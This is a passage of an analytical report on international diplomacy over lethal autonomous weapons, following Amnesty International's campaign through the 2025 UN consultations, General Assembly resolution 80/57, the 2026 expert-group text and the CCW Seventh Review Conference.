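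After an opening session, the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gave a briefing. Separate sessions followed on legal, humanitarian, security, technological and ethical questions. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2025) lists two statements by Amnesty, one after the chair's briefing and one under legal considerations. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) also lists Amnesty as a speaker at the end of the session on technology.

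Amnesty used part of its time to ask states to pass a General Assembly resolution establishing negotiations in 2026 (Acheson 2025, *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 2, No. 2*). Coyle told the meeting that autonomous weapons were increasingly a reality on the battlefield and that the need for robust international law was growing more urgent, according to Common Dreams' *Experts Warn Window for International Regulation on Killer Robots Is 'Rapidly Shrinking'*.

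Amnesty's main argument concerned the technologies that would go into these weapons, such as remote biometric recognition and software that predicts behaviour. In the passage that Acheson quotes, Amnesty called many of them inaccurate and biased, and said that some were incompatible with human rights law "by design". It argued that companies and governments had developed them with data from mass surveillance, and that using them in weapons would worsen existing harms.

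Amnesty illustrated this with automated systems for detecting fraud. A welfare office, for example, might use software to flag claimants who resemble people caught cheating before. If officials investigated one neighbourhood more than others in the past, the software will flag more people from that neighbourhood, including many who have done nothing wrong. A weapon that selects people by similar resemblances could make the same mistake. Someone whose benefits are wrongly stopped can appeal, but the weapon's victim might be dead before anyone reviewed the mistake.

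A researcher from the UN's disarmament research institute proposed addressing bias differently, by building larger and more inclusive datasets or asking companies to fix their algorithms. Acheson objected that this would give armies and police even more personal data without people's consent. Better data might well reduce mistaken matches, but it would not resolve Amnesty's complaint that the surveillance itself violates rights. A more accurate system could also be more dangerous if a government wanted to use it to target an ethnic group.

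Several governments made similar arguments. Malawi warned that algorithms in these weapons would be a "catalyst of wanton killing" driven by hatred over skin colour, gender or race. Costa Rica said that algorithmic bias could build "our worst human prejudices" into decisions about life and death. Acheson also reported concern about policing and border enforcement, but did not say which governments raised it. In the closing stages, the Stop Killer Robots coalition delivered a statement, *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), warning that autonomy in weapons would affect law enforcement and border control.

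These statements probably had little influence on Amnesty's earlier opponents. According to the speakers' list, China, India, Israel, South Korea and the United States spoke only after the chair's briefing, when the main subject was the expert group, and not in the sessions on law, technology or ethics. Russia spoke after the briefing and once more in the session on legal considerations. Most of the governments that spoke repeatedly already wanted a treaty, among them Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Mexico.

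The sceptics mostly talked about where the discussions should take place. Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States objected to any "parallel" work on the subject. Australia, speaking for 21 states, argued that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". Egypt replied that technology had moved much faster than diplomacy under the group's mandate, which was almost a decade old. Brazil complained that states were treating consensus as a unilateral veto, even over agendas.

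An Amnesty speaker took part in the lunchtime side event on 12 May, which Austria's mission to the UN organised with Stop Killer Robots. Campaigners were therefore working directly with the government that drafted the resolutions. Speakers examined surveillance and prediction tools already in use, as Amnesty did in the main meeting, and called for a ban on weapons that target people.

That ban would do most to keep autonomous weapons away from the police, but another proposal had wider support. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that most of the states calling for a treaty wanted a strict prohibition on *unpredictable* systems. Police could still use predictable systems against people under that rule.

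Two weeks later, the consultations seemed to have changed little about the work in Geneva. On 28 May, Human Rights Watch (2025) complained to the expert group that the chair's rolling text, a draft of treaty elements, still concentrated on humanitarian law. The text contained no ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, though many states and the Red Cross had asked for one.

### Resolution 80/57

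After the consultations, the coalition asked states to meet again in New York and to pass a more ambitious resolution, with the goal of negotiating a treaty in 2026. The third resolution included neither a New York meeting nor that goal. In it, the Assembly encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", without specifying where or in what form, and called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument, "with a view to future negotiation".

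This was an advance in one respect, because the operative parts of the first two resolutions had not mentioned negotiation. But the campaign was moving slowly. In May 2014, Amnesty had asked the CCW for an expert group "with a view to future negotiations", and more than eleven years later the Assembly was asking that group to finish preparing for them. The resolution also left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

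The Assembly also softened its wording on Guterres's appeals. In 2024 it noted his calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a binding treaty, but in 2025 it noted his calls to "commence" them and added his remark that the CCW's work was "moving in the right direction". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the lack of a negotiating mandate "extremely disappointing". Amnesty's position on the resolution is again on record only through the coalition, but the text fell short of what Amnesty had requested in May.

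The United States, which had voted for the first two resolutions, voted against the 2025 resolution, as did Russia. The American objection to a treaty predated the administration that took office in January 2025. In 2023 the United States had opposed both a parallel process in New York and early negotiations on a binding instrument. The 2025 text scheduled no more talks in New York, a concession by Austria that partly met the first objection. But it also named negotiation as the purpose of the Geneva talks, and the United States had still wanted to postpone negotiations.

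### Human rights law in the resolutions

In the preamble to the 2023 resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, including human rights law as well as the UN Charter and humanitarian law. It also noted the Human Rights Council's resolution of October 2022. Both passages were in line with requests from Amnesty, which had been trying to involve the Council since 2014.

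In 2024 the Assembly added international criminal law to the list, and wrote that these bodies of law apply "in relation to" autonomous weapons, replacing the earlier "to". The new wording is arguably more accurate, because the law binds people and states, as Amnesty had pointed out in its submission, and cannot bind a machine. The Assembly also added a paragraph saying that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but it included no equivalent for human rights law, which governs the police.

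Human rights were also missing from the list of perspectives that the Assembly wanted states to consider. The 2023, 2024 and 2025 resolutions all listed the same five: humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical. Human rights could still be discussed under "legal" or "ethical", as they were at the consultations in May 2025. The 2024 resolution made this easier by allowing the consultations to cover matters that the expert group had not discussed in detail.

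The 2023 and 2024 resolutions did not meet Amnesty's more specific request. Neither mentions policing, and both place the new technology in "the military domain".

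## 2026: the draft text and the Seventh Review Conference

At the start of 2026, the expert group in Geneva had one year left of a three-year mandate to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could therefore write rules without saying whether they would become a treaty. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, had been revising the draft, known as the rolling text, since 2024. The group met from 2 to 6 March and from 31 August to 4 September. In November, the Review Conference would decide what to do with the result.

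### More states ready to negotiate

In September 2025, Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was already a sufficient basis for negotiations within the CCW. By the end of that year, 46 states had taken this position. Another 26 joined them at the March session, partly through a statement by the African Group, and four more signed an updated Brazilian statement at the last session. Of these 76 states, 70 were CCW parties, a majority of the membership. The figures come from Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a tally by Stop Killer Robots' monitoring team.

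Campaigners made the count, but they based it on governments' statements to the UN. The bigger problem is that the 76 states endorsed versions of the text under discussion between May 2025 and 31 August 2026, and the group cut the text heavily over the following five days. Some of the states had also never explicitly supported a legal instrument.

Opponents were more prominent in the meetings than their share of the tally would suggest. Automated Decision Research found that of the 26 countries that spoke most often in March, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position. By the last morning of the final session, only Russia, the United States and South Korea had spoken ten times or more. Amnesty had named all three in 2018 as opponents of a binding prohibition.

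Varella (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that many delegations in March wanted strong rules to uphold human control, ethical standards and the protection of civilians. Russia and the United States said existing law was enough. In den Bosch told Reuters, in an article carried by ThePrint, that opponents of this view argue new rules are needed to close gaps in accountability, because humanitarian law places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Amnesty made much the same point about police robots in 2015.

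On 25 August, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated their joint appeal for new rules. They called the group's work "an ideal basis" for negotiations.

### The last week of drafting

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version delegates discussed in March, opened with a warning that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". Governments could therefore accept a paragraph provisionally without losing leverage over the rest, but any one of them could also hold up the whole report on the last night.

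In den Bosch circulated a draft report on 7 July and a revision on 3 September. The text was still unfinished on Friday 4 September, when the session was due to end. The chair suspended the meeting, asked delegates to return at half past seven that evening, and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that allows a meeting to run past midnight and still officially end on time. The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September.

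Human Rights Watch considered the report "significantly watered down". It still included a definition of the weapons, a statement that compliance with international law requires human judgement and control, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes to provisions with wide support. The group removed references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the text from international law in general to international humanitarian law.

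The definition remained fairly broad. According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, in den Bosch put on record that it depends on what a system "is capable of doing". The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore could not keep a weapon outside the definition by saying that it was designed mainly for remote control. This matters for weapons like the KUB-BLA, a Russian munition that an operator or its own guidance system can reportedly direct.

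An exception for a "specific group of targets" narrows the definition. If a commander sees six tanks on a video feed and sends a munition to attack those six, the commander has chosen the group, so the munition appears to fall outside the definition, even if it steers itself to each tank. If the commander sends it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the munition determines which objects to hit and the definition applies. By the same reasoning, a weapon that searches a town for anyone matching a profile would count as autonomous.

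### Amnesty's demands and the September text

In 2024, Amnesty asked for a binding treaty that would ban systems outside meaningful human control and systems that target people, regulate all other systems, and apply human rights law to policing. Amnesty does not appear to have submitted a working paper to the expert group in 2026, based on UNODA's list of documents (2026). The ICRC submitted one, in which it argued for one of the bans Amnesty wanted.

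The demand for a ban on systems outside meaningful human control came closest to being met. The draft had the two-part structure that the Stop Killer Robots coalition had promoted since 2019, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered by Bonnie Docherty, called this structure "a valuable framework". The adopted text also makes human judgement and control a condition of complying with the law. However, the negotiators did not use the campaigners' word "meaningful". The March draft called for "context appropriate" judgement and control, and a speaker from Stop Killer Robots took part in a side event on 1 September whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

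The removal of predictability from the text matters more than the removal of the adjective. A commander who cannot predict roughly what a weapon will do has little control over it, however the text describes that control. Amnesty had relied on this point in its 2024 submission on policing. The group also removed the basis for a strict prohibition on unpredictable systems, which most states that wanted a treaty had favoured. Negotiators could still derive a requirement of predictability from the general wording on control, but they would have to win that argument again.

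Amnesty also wanted its bans to cover development, production and trade. The September text no longer covers design and development, and mainly deals with how armed forces use these weapons. This is a loss for campaigners because a weapon is easier to stop before anyone has paid for it.

The group did not include a ban on targeting people, so an army could still use autonomous weapons against enemy soldiers if it could do so within the ordinary rules of war. In August the ICRC (2026) recommended that any future treaty prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". It also wanted to restrict the remaining systems to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A civilian lorry becomes a legitimate target only if soldiers are using it, which is much harder for a sensor to detect than a tank. The ICRC otherwise supported the draft, and wrote in its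 *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the elements captured "much of the substance" of three years of discussion.

The September text was a setback for Amnesty because it is about humanitarian law and leaves out human rights law. A text about international law in general would have included human rights law without naming it. The General Assembly had affirmed in 2023 that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons, so the experts in Geneva adopted a narrower text than governments had already accepted in New York. Human rights law still binds states, but a treaty based on the September text would not explain what that law requires for autonomous weapons. Amnesty had been asking for that explanation since 2014.

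The same change excludes most policing, because humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. The text would not cover an armed robot that police sent to a stabbing in a block of flats, however little control anyone had over it. Stop Killer Robots had anticipated the problem and held a side event called "Humanitarian and rights concerns unaddressed" on the first day of the session.

The group left open whether the rules in its text would be binding, so governments and campaigners who disagreed on that point could both support it. On the last day, Türkiye said it could accept the text because it understood it to create no new obligations, and every "must" in it to restate duties that a state already had. In Türkiye's view, the references to human control did not require constant direct control or go beyond existing humanitarian law. It added that nobody should treat the text as a foundation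 for a binding treaty, or even as a step towards one. Human Rights Watch nevertheless thought the adopted text was a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations.

### New York in October and the call of 12 November

In October, the General Assembly's First Committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth year in a row. The resolution received 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than resolution 80/57 received the year before and one fewer than in 2023, so support in New York had only returned to about its 2023 level.

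On 12 November, four days before the Review Conference, Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and other groups jointly called on governments to negotiate a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to advancing military technology. A programme director at Amnesty, quoted in Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026), said that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and that meaningful constraints were needed now.

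Amnesty's case had changed since 2015, when it had to rely on brochures for police robots whose operators still decided when to fire. By 2026 there were growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, though much of the coverage concerned semi-autonomous systems that leave some decisions to people. Reports of use make the subject more urgent, but they also weaken the comparison with the pre-emptive ban on blinding lasers. Amnesty International USA's *Arms Control* argues that once such weapons are widespread and normal, it will be "politically, if not practically, impossible" to create and enforce limits that comply with human rights. If so, each further year of talks makes a strong treaty less likely.

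### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, with Julien Thöni of Switzerland presiding. Governments disagreed about how long further talks should last and what they should produce. Peru wanted two years of work aimed at a binding protocol. Britain, France and Germany supported negotiations but would have left the legal status of the result open. The United States proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text, and Russia resisted binding limits.

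Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the week, gave the coalition's own count. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) gave a similar figure of around 100. Both are well below the 130 states that Automated Decision Research lists as supporters of a binding instrument. That list is a running total of positions taken since its monitoring began and must include countries outside the CCW, because the convention has only 128 parties. The figure of 98 is therefore probably the better guide to opinion at the conference. If all 98 were parties, they made up about three quarters of the membership. The 68 states that called for a legal instrument in 2021 had also been unable to open negotiations without consensus.

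The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, with meetings in March and August 2027. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. Thöni explained in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties had settled on "elaborate".

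The compromise used Peru's timetable and left the instrument's legal status open, as the three European governments had proposed. The United States did not get its five years, but it avoided a commitment to a treaty. The new mandate is better for campaigners than the old one, because the expert group had been asked only for the elements of an instrument and governments must now try to write the instrument itself. Any party can still insist at the end that the instrument be a political declaration, or refuse to accept it.

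Thöni called the deal a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament and said it proved that multilateral diplomacy could still deliver "concrete results". A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the deal was disappointing "but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots said that the mandate "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument", and its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, warned that delay put civilians at risk. Verity Coyle, who had criticised the 2021 conference while advising Amnesty, was now deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch. She also called the outcome disappointing, because "the technology is racing ahead".

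The coalition's reaction is harsh but understandable. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC asked governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026, and the new talks could last until late 2028 without producing one. Still, the United States and Russia both joined a consensus to write some kind of international instrument, which the parties could not agree to do in 2021.

Thöni expected the next stage to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows under regulation. This is the same two-part design, but based only on humanitarian law, so Amnesty would have to reopen the question of scope to get policing covered. The ICRC would be an ally on the question of targeting people. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement made during the conference, urged states to preserve human control over the use of force. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions*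 (2026), published on its law and policy blog on 3 December, called on governments to revisit a specific prohibition on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### The dispute over observers

Russia also objected to the conference's rules of procedure, in a dispute over the role of observers. The dispute forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Diplomats said the negotiators spent hours of the last night arguing over a few words.

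The CCW parties had already held one very short meeting. In November 2025, they cut their annual meeting from three days to one and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will. They approved the dates of the 2026 expert sessions and other administrative decisions, but skipped the general debate, where governments and observers could have argued about policy.

Such disputes hurt Amnesty more than they hurt governments. Diplomats who lose a formal meeting can keep talking in a side room or by telephone, but Amnesty's standing in the CCW is largely limited to permission to attend and speak. In a formal meeting it can also note what each delegation says, and its national sections can then challenge those governments at home. When the bargaining moves to private rooms, campaigners depend on friendly diplomats to tell them who objected to what. Journalists have the same problem,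 and Reuters relied on unnamed diplomats for its account of the final night.

Russia can benefit from the argument about observers even if it loses, because the argument takes up time that delegates could spend discussing weapons. Any party can cause such a delay, since the conference needs consensus on its procedure. Campaigners could face the same problem at the meetings in 2027.

### Whether the treaty question holds back useful rules

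Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) thinks the debate over whether to have a treaty is holding back rules that would be useful with or without one.

An army does not need a treaty to test a weapon properly, train its operators, or limit how long the weapon searches for targets. In March, SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented a related idea to delegates at a side event on military procurement. When a defence ministry orders a weapon, it specifies how people will work with it, and it can commission legal reviews and tests before accepting delivery. A government could use procurement contracts to require more human control next year, while a treaty would probably take much longer to negotiate and ratify.

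The September text also gives Blanchard some support. The experts reached consensus on it partly because they left its legal nature open, and Türkiye said it could join the consensus only on that understanding.

Campaigners answer that governments will not keep to voluntary rules once the weapons are common. A government that limits its own weapons by contract can drop the limits in the next contract, and has a strong incentive to if its enemies have no such limits. A treaty does not remove that incentive, but it gives governments more to lose by breaking the rules and gives other governments a legal basis for complaint.

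Campaigners could also cite the expert group's last week as a reason to keep demanding a treaty. The group's mandate explicitly did not require it to write one, yet Russia, the United States and others still had predictability, reliability and ethics removed from the text. They evidently objected to more than the legal form, so Amnesty and its allies might gain little by dropping the demand unless some of those governments would accept stronger rules in return.
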